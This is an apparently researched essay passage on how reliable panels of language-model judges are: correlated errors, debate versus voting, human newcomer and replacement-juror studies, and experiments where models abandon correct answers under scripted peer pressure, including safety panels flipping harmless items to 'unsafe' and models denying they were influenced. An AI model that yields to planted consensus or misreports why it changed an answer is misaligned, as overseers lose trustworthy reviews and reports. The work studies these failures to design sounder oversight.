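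Kim and colleagues' main measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on the same questions. For a vote, this matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it with nine models from seven companies. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a model made an error if it disagreed with the most common label. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth about

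*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. Here *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Two other datasets gave values of about 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The majority was right on 72% of items, which is 22 points below Kohli's simulation of independent judges and about the same as the best single model. On the other two datasets, the best single model clearly beat the majority. Established methods of weighting the votes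 closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulation, even when given the correct answers.

Using Kohli's 0.39 for *c* in the five-judge illustration would be too optimistic, even though *c* there equals the correlation between two judges' errors. For nine judges with the average accuracy of Kohli's models, the same calculation predicts that the majority will be right at least 79% of the time, compared with the actual 72%. Real mistakes can make the majority wrong without being shared by every judge, since it is enough for five of the nine to fail on the same item.

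People often disagree on Kohli's task, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect those mistakes to be more independent.

If judges share mistakes, looking for new evidence may be better than adding judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for fact-checking. It estimates when a panel's judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the riskiest approvals for a further check against evidence.

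### Same-model and mixed-model teams

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, used 23 small open models to compare teams of copies of one model with teams of different models. They also included an equal-compute baseline, which uses the same number of model calls but no discussion. Three agents answering in each of three rounds produce nine answers, so the baseline was a majority vote over nine independent answers.

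For copies of one model, average accuracy over four tasks was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. The vote did significantly better than debate on commonsense questions, and there was no clear difference on the other tasks. Agents in the debate also processed 3.4 times as much text, because they had to reread each other's answers.

Voting improves accuracy, which shows that copies of a model don't make exactly the same mistakes, but the gain is much smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent. On school mathematics problems, nine votes raised average accuracy from 87.9% to 91.0%. Nine independent judges, each right 87.9% of the time, would reach more than 99%. The comparison is rough because the averages combine models of very different strength.

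Ferreira and colleagues also tried to make the copies more varied by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Using a range of temperatures instead of a single one made no significant difference to the vote.

Across 80 groups of three different models, debate reached 88.4% on average, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models reached 89.4%. In debate, mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies. But mixing models improved a vote without discussion at least as much as it improved debate.

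It is less clear whether a mixed team is better than copies of its strongest member. Team accuracy mostly followed the strength of the members, from 76% for three weak models to 94% for three strong ones, and variety brought no extra benefit after controlling for strength. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more, though voting did even better in those cases. These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's result that the best single judge matches or beats the panel.

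Part of the difference comes from how the two studies make the comparison. Ferreira and colleagues compare nine answers from a team with one answer from its best member, so some of the improvement may come from asking more times. Kohli's judges answer once each. Comparing nine answers from a mixed team with nine from its best member would separate the benefit of variety from that of repetition.

### What an empty context makes independent

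An empty context keeps instances from copying each other's mistakes, so a vote among them can remove mistakes that the model makes on some runs but not on others. Mistakes that come from the shared weights remain. Opinions can also converge without any contact between instances. When Fadel and colleagues gave 25 instances different opinions and let each reread only its own earlier replies, the spread of opinions fell by 44% on average over ten rounds. Fresh instances can also share a mistake if they all receive the same misleading material, such as a false code comment.

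In the code review, the five reviewers' first answers, three "unsafe" and two "safe", were already blind judgements. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each reviewer was right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, "unsafe" would have a 70% chance of being correct. The sixth reviewer's answer would raise this to 84%. These figures are too high for copies of one model, but the split shows that the model's answer to this question varies between runs. A few more fresh instances would help show which answer it gives more often.

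If all five had said "safe" at the start, a sixth copy would probably have said the same, and its agreement would have added little. A different model would have been more likely to notice a flaw the five had missed, although Kohli's results suggest it might well have missed it too. Testing the login code could reveal the flaw even if every model missed it.

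## Newcomers in human groups and replacement jurors

A newcomer's independent opinion helps a group only if the newcomer keeps it after joining. Psychologists have studied this by replacing the members of small groups one at a time, and courts face a similar problem when a juror drops out during deliberations and must be replaced. In both settings, newcomers have missed the earlier discussion and join people who have already formed positions.

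### How long an exaggerated norm lasted

A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimetres. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to test whether a false belief could persist in a group after the people who introduced it had left. Most members of their starting groups were confederates working for the experimenters, who called out exaggerated distances. The naive members went along with them. The experimenters then replaced one member at a time with a new naive person, beginning with the confederates. Everyone gave estimates aloud, so newcomers could hear the others' estimates.

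*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that significant traces of the exaggeration remained for about four or five replacements after the last confederate had left. The estimates then tended to return to the level of groups that had never included a confederate. Until then, people with no reason to mislead anyone were passing the exaggeration on. In the code review, replacing the two insistent reviewers after the other three had given way would likewise leave three sincere supporters of merging.

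A simple calculation shows how a norm can outlast the people who introduced it and still decay. Suppose a group of four starts with three confederates. Each naive member settles on an estimate partway between their own perception and the average of the other three, then sticks to it. If they move halfway towards the others, 36% of the exaggeration remains in the group's average when the last confederate leaves, and 7% remains after five more replacements. If they move four fifths of the way, 70% remains when the last confederate leaves and 41% after five more replacements. The exaggeration would end as soon as the last confederate left if newcomers ignored the others, and would last forever if they copied the others completely.

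The light never moved, so the level the estimates returned to was also wrong. Replacing participants removed the error the confederates had introduced, but not the error all participants shared. Likewise, fresh model instances that share weights can't remove the errors they have in common.

The wording of the instructions also affected how long the norm lasted. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1977 follow-up in which Zucker emphasised in the instructions that participants belonged to an organisation, and newcomers adopted the exaggerated norm more faithfully.

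### Newcomers who could learn from results

Unlike participants in the light experiment, those in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) could find out that they were wrong. Groups of four students chose between anagrams on red cards and on blue cards. Each member earned 10 cents when the group solved a red anagram and 25 cents when it solved a blue one, but after a blue one the group had to wait before continuing. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 "generations" in all.

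An anagram took about a minute, so red paid roughly 10 cents a minute. The value of blue depended on the length of the wait, and the researchers ran six groups with each length:

| Wait after a blue anagram | Approximate pay from blue, per minute | Difference in pay from choosing only red, per person over 12 minutes | What the groups came to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12.5 cents | 14 cents less | Weak preference for blue, with many shifts |
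| 2 minutes | 8.3 cents | 25 cents more | Mostly red, but two groups later shifted heavily towards blue |
| 3 minutes | 6.3 cents | 52 cents more | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

The third column comes from lines that Baum and colleagues fitted to the groups' actual earnings. Groups tended to settle on the option that paid better, and did so more reliably when the difference was large.

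Nobody could earn anything until all four members agreed, so the existing members usually began instructing a newcomer at once. Most of what they told newcomers was accurate, but in the groups with longer waits about 10% was false, such as overstatements of how long the wait lasted. Baum and colleagues suggest that such exaggeration might make newcomers comply sooner. Members rarely gave bare orders such as "Just choose red".

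A group could still get stuck even as new members kept arriving. In two pilot groups with a two-minute wait, members chose only blue, although red paid more. The experimenter eventually made them take some red anagrams. The whole group could see that no wait followed, but members usually failed to notice and went straight back to blue. When a group worked out the true payoffs, it was typically because one person guessed the length of the wait and what it cost, then told the others.

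The experiment can't show whether turnover helped, because every group had it. Mesoudi and Whiten raise a related problem with several replacement experiments in which performance improved, including this one. None of these experiments gave a single person the same amount of time on the task, so one person working alone might have improved as much. For language models, an equal-compute baseline tests this possibility.

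Feedback on the results probably made the task easier than many real decisions. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* argues that such experiments usually give participants immediate and accurate payoffs, which may exaggerate how easily groups improve. In its own experiment, a costly practice that did not work persisted because it was visually appealing. Five reviewers who discuss code without running it get no payoffs, so their situation is closer to the light experiment than to the anagrams.

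The kind of information predecessors pass on can affect a group's behaviour even when every member is new. In a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher, which Mesoudi and Whiten also review, successive pairs of people played a game in which each player chose one of two options without communicating. They earned money only if they chose the same one, and each option favoured a different player. Some pairs saw the choices and payoffs of all earlier pairs, while others received written or spoken advice from the pair before them. Advice produced long periods in which pair after pair settled on the same option, whereas the record alone produced constant fluctuation.

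That game had no correct option, and a stable convention was useful to the players. In a code review, the same stability could be harmful. An organiser who replaces all five reviewers but gives the new ones the old recommendation may carry the capture over. Passing on test results without the recommendation would be safer.

### When teams take up a newcomer's idea

The newcomers in these experiments mostly adapted to the group. Research on work teams looks at the opposite case, where a newcomer knows something useful and tries to change what the team does. Teams often ignore that knowledge. Kane and Rink (2016), in *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, cite a review of 50 years of research that found its use to be relatively uncommon. Newcomers also contribute to this. They tend to adopt the team's working norms and keep their ideas to themselves, according to Rink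 and Ellemers (2009) in *De invloed van nieuwkomers op teaminnovatie*.

Teams are more receptive to newcomers' ideas when they have reason to doubt their current approach. In an experiment by Choi and Levine, which Kane and Rink cite, three-person teams monitored planes in a simulated airspace. After one shift, a confederate replaced one of the members and suggested a new strategy. The suggestion had more influence on teams that had just failed than on those that had succeeded, and more on teams whose original strategy had been assigned by the experimenters than on those that had chosen their own. Kane and Rink add that groups tend to listen when the merits of the newcomer's knowledge are obvious.

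This is a problem for late entry as a safeguard against capture. A captured group has already chosen its answer and usually has no failure to learn from, so it is likely to be least receptive to newcomers when it most needs correcting. A newcomer who can point to a failed test should be more persuasive than one who merely disagrees.

Social acceptance can also affect whether a group uses a newcomer's knowledge. In Kane and Rink's experiments, newcomers proposed a better work routine, saying either what "we" should do or what "I" had learned and "you" should do. Groups were more willing to accept permanent newcomers who said "we", and this acceptance made them more willing to use the newcomers' knowledge. The wording made no such difference for temporary newcomers, and groups' willingness to use their knowledge did not depend on accepting them. An earlier experiment by Rink and Ellemers likewise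 found that groups with a temporary newcomer concentrated on the task and used the newcomer's knowledge without treating them as a full member. If this applies to models at all, it favours an instance that joins briefly to give its answer over one that joins for the rest of the discussion.

A newcomer may also help indirectly. Gruenfeld, Martorana and Fan (2000), in *What do groups learn from their worldliest members*, temporarily sent some members to other groups. After they returned, all members produced more unique ideas than before. But the group was less likely to use the returning members' ideas, and saw those members as involved but argumentative. The returning members were not strangers, but the result suggests that counting how often a group adopts a newcomer's answer may miss part of the newcomer's effect.

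Several other studies measured what groups produced when their membership changed, with mixed results:

- Choi and Thompson (2005) found that groups whose membership changed between tasks generated more ideas, and more kinds of ideas, than groups with fixed membership. Productive newcomers also made the existing members more creative.
- Rose and Felton, in a 1955 experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, found the reverse when groups interpreted ink blots. Fixed groups produced more new interpretations, perhaps because people who moved between groups could repeat the ones they had already given elsewhere.
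- *Membership Matters* followed 22 groups of three to five people. Groups with a temporary "guest" or with absences did better than stable groups on a task that required them to reflect on how they worked together, but not on other types of task.

The first two studies measured the number of ideas, and a group with more ideas may still choose the wrong one. The third study is more relevant to capture, because a group that examines how it reached agreement may notice that two members did most of the persuading. But it gives no reason to expect that the group will answer the question itself more accurately.

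### Replacement jurors

Many courts appoint alternate jurors, who hear the whole trial and replace any juror who becomes unable to serve. An alternate who joins after deliberations have begun has seen the evidence but heard none of the discussion, like a sixth reviewer who gets the code and the test results but not the other five reviewers' comments. Judges have worried that an alternate would not keep an independent view once in the jury room.

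In *United States v. Lamb*, a 1975 Ninth Circuit case, a jury found a man guilty of bank robbery after almost four hours, but the judge rejected the verdict as inconsistent with the instructions. One juror, distressed by a co-worker's death, had meanwhile asked to withdraw. The judge replaced her with an alternate and told the jury to "begin at the beginning." It returned a guilty verdict 29 minutes later.

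The appeals court overturned the conviction. The federal rule at the time required judges to discharge alternates once deliberations began, and the majority thought the rule was well founded. It wrote that joining a jury that has already agreed has a substantial "inherent coercive effect" on the newcomer, and that the quick second verdict appeared to be a sign of coercion. Two dissenting judges replied that the first jury had spent only about 83 minutes in serious deliberation, and that a quick verdict was unsurprising because the evidence included three eyewitnesses and a confession. The foreman and the alternate had also told the trial judge that the new jury discussed all the evidence.

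The 29 minutes fit both accounts. Eleven jurors who repeated their earlier conclusion would finish quickly, but so would twelve people who reconsidered a strong case. An experiment with mock juries could distinguish between these accounts by giving the same case to juries with one replaced member and to entirely new juries. If starting over works, both kinds of jury should convict about equally often.

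The majority also warned that a lone juror who could not in good conscience vote to convict might pretend to be ill and leave the decision to an alternate. The jury would then lose its only dissenter, and the alternate would face eleven jurors who agree. An organiser of AI reviewers could cause the same problem by replacing whichever instance is holding up a decision.

In its notes to the *Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules at first shared the court's doubts. It saw no apparent way to undo the effect of the earlier deliberations. The committee thought that even if the jury started again, the continuing jurors would probably still be influenced by those deliberations and the newcomer would feel somewhat intimidated. It preferred to let the remaining eleven jurors finish. In 1999, however, it amended Rule 24(c) so that judges can keep alternates away from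 the deliberations and use them to replace jurors midway. The judge must then instruct the jury to begin its deliberations anew. In its note on the change, the committee wrote that keeping alternates might be especially appropriate in long, costly and complicated cases, but it did not answer its earlier doubt about whether jurors can start over.

Courts try to achieve this through instructions. The Ninth Circuit's *Resumption of Deliberations After Alternate Juror is Added* (2019) tells jurors to consider the evidence "as if the previous deliberations had never occurred," and acknowledges that starting over may be frustrating. New Jersey Courts' *Judge's Instructions When Alternate Juror Empaneled After Deliberations Have Begun* (2016) goes further and tells jurors they are now "a new jury" and must give no weight to the departed juror's opinions. It also cites a case in which an appeals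 court reversed a conviction because a juror joined after the jury had announced it was deadlocked.

Research on the light illusion suggests that these instructions are hard for jurors to follow. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect*, people in the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's original studies who had judged the light in a group still relied on the group's standard when they later judged it alone. This shows that a group's influence can last after the group has gone, but it doesn't directly test the instructions, because nobody had told these people to disregard the group's standard.

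### Recording the newcomer's view first

The jurors and the newcomers in the light experiment could hear the group before committing to an answer. *Extending the stepladder technique* (Rogelberg and O'Connor, 1998) examines a technique in which people join a group one at a time, and each presents a solution before hearing the group's. It is less clear whether this leads to better decisions. In the original research, each step lasted a fixed seven minutes, and Rogelberg and O'Connor point out that a technique that depends on such strict timing may be impractical.

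People who form their own view before joining a group soon drift toward the group's view. In Sherif's studies, people who had first estimated alone how far a light appeared to move converged on a consensus once they judged it together. Recording the newcomer's view first therefore helps mainly if someone later uses the record.

In *Lamb*, a provisional verdict written down by the alternate before she met the other jurors could have clarified what happened. If she had written "guilty", the suspicion that they coerced her would have been much weaker. If she had written "not guilty" and then voted to convict 29 minutes later, the court would have known that she changed her mind, but not whether she did so because of argument or pressure.

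### Differences between people and models

Some of the pressures on human newcomers may be absent or much weaker in language models. People may conform because they fear disapproval, even when the right answer is obvious. *The power of social influence* describes Asch's original experiment, in which participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the trials in which the rest of the group did. A juror may also want to go home, and an employee has to keep working with the same colleagues. Neither concern applies to a model instance, but it may have learned to write as if they did, because its training text comes largely from people. Experiments therefore have to establish how far it defers.

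Other differences make the human results too favourable a guide to fresh model instances. Each new person in the light experiment had separate eyes and a separate history, whereas fresh instances of one model share all their weights. A human group may also value a newcomer for experience gained elsewhere, but a copy of the same model has no comparable advantage unless the organiser gives it different evidence or tools.

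The clearest advantage of models over jurors is that an organiser can delete the discussion from every reviewer's context and run all of them again. When a replacement joins a jury, the judge can only ask the other eleven jurors to set aside what they heard. An organiser gives up this advantage by leaving the discussion in context and telling the reviewers to ignore it.

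## How language models respond when shown the answers of others

A fresh instance that reads the group's answers can no longer give a blind judgement, and studies of jurors and students can't show how much those answers will influence its own. Researchers have measured this influence by showing models a list of other participants' answers and checking whether the models change theirs. Almost all of these experiments use scripted peers, whose answers the researchers write in advance, so there is no live discussion. Most of the models tested are also small, open and well behind the best current systems.

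### Asch's experiment and its counterpart for models

In Asch's experiment, people said which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after confederates in the same room had named a wrong one. *The power of social influence* cites a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was 25%, lower than in the original. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that Asch's participants often dissented, about two thirds of the time when the group was unanimous and 95% of the time when a large majority was not quite unanimous. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a single ally who gave the right answer cut the error rate from about 32% to 5.5%.

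Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a similar test for models with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answers each question alone and, in a separate run, after six scripted peers have answered. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model got right alone but wrong after the peers. When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the rate was 10% for Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters), 24% for GPT-4o and 40% for Gemma 2 27B. Some smaller models had much higher rates, such as 95% for Qwen2 7B, compared with 29% for the 72B version.

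In this test, the model has no earlier answer of its own in its context, so it is in the same position as a fresh instance that reads the group's answers before forming a view.

BenchForm also tests the effect of the peers' track record. In one version, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. The average rate for the largest model in each of five series was 31%, compared with 24% without the history. In another version, the peers are wrong at first and right at the end, and the models missed 47% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. A newcomer to the code review who read the whole transcript could come to trust or distrust reviewers based on what they said about earlier bugs.

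Asking a model whether it was influenced is not a reliable check. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases in which they had conformed. Llama 3 70B's responses acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B's denied it in 253 of 260.

### Headcount, emphasis and dissent

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question alone, and then again after reading scripted peers' answers. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions without answer options.

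| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, answers only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Unanimous wrong peers who sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Unanimous wrong peers with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When the models abandoned a correct MMLU answer, they switched to the peers' option 84% of the time. A random choice among the three wrong options would match it only a third of the time, so confusion from the extra text does not fully explain the switches.

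The number of wrong peers mattered more than how certain they sounded. Going from one wrong peer to four doubled the rate on MMLU, while expressions of certainty lowered it in at least 21 of the 23 models. In the code review, the three colleagues whom the two insistent reviewers have already won over may therefore sway a newcomer more than the reviewers' insistence does. This fits the earlier calculation, in which newcomers who side with the larger group strengthen a subgroup that has already made converts.

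Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when it faced one wrong peer. On MMLU, 14.7% of these still changed when it faced four. Conformity rates on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% between models. Model size did not predict these rates, but accuracy did, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. A fresh reviewer is therefore easiest to sway on the questions it is least likely to answer correctly.

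One correct dissenter lowered the MMLU rate from 22.8% to 15.3%. The dissenter's answer seems to have mattered more than the break in unanimity, because a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had no clear effect on average. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who dissents from a wrong majority is right, so a fresh reviewer who keeps dissenting could help colleagues who still have doubts.

But this result doesn't always hold. In BenchForm, when the peers had a good record, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's conformity rate from about 30% to about 40%. Soffer and colleagues also found that a correct ally labelled as a member of the majority's group made no significant difference.

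### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Hussain and Nielbo measure both resistance and receptivity, because a model that never changes its answer can't be misled or corrected. Resistance is the share of a model's correct answers that it keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right one. With no special instructions, resistance on MMLU averaged 74.9% and receptivity averaged 59.6%.

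Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, including one that told the model to reflect and one that gave it an independent-minded persona. Each prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On each of the three datasets, a plot of resistance against receptivity for the five prompts and for no special prompt fell close to a downward line (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). On MMLU, the reflection prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. To avoid this trade-off, they wrote another prompt that asked the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

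Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the model is right and its peers are all wrong, and *b* the share on which the model is wrong and its peers are all right. The reflection prompt changes accuracy by

0.079*a* − 0.153*b*

which is positive only if *a* is more than about 1.9 times *b*. That may be true of a group captured by a wrong answer, but an organiser who knew this would not need the prompt.

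The prompts fail because a peer's answer alone doesn't show whether the peer is right. A prompt can make the model rely more on its own view, but it provides no basis for deciding when the model should.

Asking the model to work through the problem before answering can provide a check. This raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on 20 MMLU subjects in mathematics and the physical sciences, but made no clear difference on the 37 subjects that mostly test recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, which weakens the result somewhat, although a rater who knew only the rule for dividing them placed 56 of the 57 the same way. On GPQA, where the models were right only 37% of the time, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo expect tools to work better than reasoning but haven't tested this. In a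 code review, for example, the model could check an answer by running the login code.

Withholding the group's answers entirely prevents them from misleading a newly added model, but also from correcting it. An organiser can avoid choosing between withholding and showing the answers by recording the new model's judgement before showing it the discussion.

It is less clear whether models are generally easier to mislead than to correct. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that they are, based on tests using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six scripted peers. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When they all gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that became right rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

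Part of this difference comes from the study's baseline, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six peers right adds only three correct votes, while making them unanimously wrong removes all three correct votes and puts six behind one wrong answer. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder.

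### The same answer without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, two of the same researchers, Hu and Qu (2026), later tested whether peers were needed for models to change their answers. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six added lines and answered again. In the main condition, each line stated a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", and named no speaker. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% in a baseline where the prompt only asked them to double-check.

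Adding speakers changed this much less:

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| Six wrong assertions by numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six wrong assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six wrong assertions by named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| Six wrong assertions by a panel of experts | 79.4% |

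So most of what looked like deference to peers was a response to the stated answer itself. Six lines giving the correct answer, with no speaker named, raised the share of wrong answers that became right from 7.6% to 63.1%. With this baseline, the models were about as easy to correct as to mislead.

Removing names from a transcript therefore leaves most of the contamination in place for a late entrant. Merging repeated comments, as Fadel and colleagues do, may not help much either. In a smaller test with two of the models, a single wrong line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 74.7% for six identical lines and 62.7% for six named speakers. However, the models in this test were small, and the lines contained no arguments.

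An organiser would have to remove the verdicts as well as the names, which is hard because a comment that line 40 skips the password check also implies that the code is unsafe. Telling the newcomer to ignore the text seems to be only a partial substitute. When Hu and Qu introduced the lines as an unrelated random string, the same two models still abandoned 52% of their correct answers. A confident answer could still be contaminated, since the models gave the wrong answers they switched to an average probability of 0.92.

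Anonymity does help with a different problem, agents favouring an answer because of whose it is. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied this in live debates where each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's, labelled as such. When the two answers differed, a 32B Qwen model on MMLU adopted its peer's answer more often than it repeated its own, with a difference of 0.608 between the two rates. Without the labels, the difference fell to 0.024, so the labels had made the agent favour its peer, whatever the two answers were. A fresh instance has no previous answer in the transcript, so it has no such label to remove.

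### Whether the instance has already answered

If models respond so strongly to text in their context, their own earlier answers should influence them too. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. They used only questions the model had answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again.

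In the main runs, the model could see its first answer. In one variation, a note saying that it had submitted an answer replaced that answer. In another, the model saw the peers' answers before giving its own. The table shows how often each model gave the peers' answer.

| Model | Own answer visible | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
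| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

The condition in the last column is closest to a fresh instance. Three of the four models were easier to sway when they had no recorded position, and the average across all four rose from about 40% to about 60%. Llama was harder to sway, though its different prompt format, which put the peers' statements in the user's message, may have contributed. Ni and Zou treat the comparison as exploratory, and the last condition was worded slightly differently from the other two.

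The models also differ much less in the last column than in the first, so much of the apparent difference in their independence may come from how strongly they stick to an answer they can see.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two latitudes for a city and was then told that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other one. It changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see its first choice and 85.0% when it couldn't. When its first choice was hidden, the model switched too readily. If its initial confidence was below about 0.77, it switched more often than not even when the prompt described the advice as no better than chance. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

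On an easy task, the researchers sometimes showed Gemma a wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed that answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 9% when they showed it its real answer, so it was not simply copying its earlier answer.

An instance that will read the discussion should therefore usually answer first and keep that answer in its context. But when Gemma could see its earlier choice and received no advice, it became more confident than its accuracy justified, so a visible answer can also make an instance less likely to correct a mistake.

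Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity. The country in the example never appears in the transcript, so any trace of Spain has to come from the model's own processing. When the models switched to the group's answer with their own earlier answer hidden, their internal activity still contained the original intermediate step more often than an unrelated one. This held in all four models. An instance can therefore agree with the group while still computing the basis for a different answer, though this doesn't show that it "believes" that answer. When three copies of each model debated live, votes based on internal activity were no more accurate in the first round than the answers the copies stated.

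### Voting after everyone has read the same message

A vote can correct for one swayed reviewer, but not for a whole panel swayed in the same direction. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six open models, five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Each model judged whether 200 items from each of six datasets were safe, first alone and then after a message from six scripted peers, who either gave the wrong label or abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

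On harmless items, the false-alarm rates were:

| What the reviewers read | Average reviewer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| The item only | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One harmless item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six reviewers called it safe when judging alone but unsafe after the peers called it unsafe.

Voting made the result worse than the average reviewer's because most reviewers had already moved. An average of 87.5% could mean, for example, that five reviewers flag everything and the sixth flags a quarter of the items. Four votes are enough to flag an item, so the vote would then flag everything. Several fresh instances that read the same captured transcript could fail in the same way, so adding more would not be a safeguard. Six blind judgements did far better, at 21.6%, although the rate would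 have been only 8.6% if the reviewers' mistakes had been independent.

The panel's false alarms doubled even with the silent peers, which asserted nothing. Some of that increase may come from asking the reviewers a second time.

Reviewers were much more likely to yield to pressure toward "unsafe" than toward "safe". When a message contradicted the verdict a reviewer gave when its peers were silent, the reviewer adopted the message's verdict 75.3% of the time if that verdict was "unsafe" but only 16.8% of the time if it was "safe". The two figures come from different mixes of items and reviewers, but they are consistent with the panel's results on harmful items, where wrong messages raised the share the panel missed only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

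The models' resistance to the answer "safe" depended on who gave it, so it may offer only limited reassurance for the code review, where the insistent pair give that answer. When a single supposed senior authority called a harmful item safe, four of the six models often agreed. Qwen2.5 7B reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed 75.8%.

Hu and Qu's safety-panel study also included a small test of four OpenAI models on about 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. After the "unsafe" message, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged every item it had first called safe. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 8% to 20% of such items, depending on the dataset, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini flagged 12% to 58%, so newer models were not consistently more resistant. A follow-up instruction to think independently restored only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model where Hu and Qu could measure this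 reliably.

### Peers labelled as the model's own kind

Labels can matter, as the supposed authority shows, even though most of the effect remains when the speaker is removed. Soffer and colleagues tested group labels on 12 open models and nine tasks, with seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the labels put the peers in the model's own group and 7.6% when the labels put them in another group. Even when the groups were meaningless, models in the "blue" group followed blue peers 16.4% of the time and green peers 4.2%.

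In Soffer and colleagues' study, models followed peers labeled as AI 17.4% of the time and peers labeled as human 11.8% of the time. The rate for human peers was not clearly different from the rate without labels. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) seems to find the opposite, since its four models conformed more to human experts than to other language models. The word "expert" may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues found that calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, while saying they were not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%.

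A dissenter's label also affected conformity. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. An organiser who brings in a different model as the fresh dissenter, and tells the others that it is different, might therefore make them more likely to follow the majority.

Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

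A newcomer may not need to know that the five code reviewers are copies of itself. Describing them as outsiders could make the newcomer less likely to follow them, but not necessarily more accurate. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, and the trade-off Hussain and Nielbo found suggests that a newcomer that discounts outsiders would also ignore them more often when they are right.

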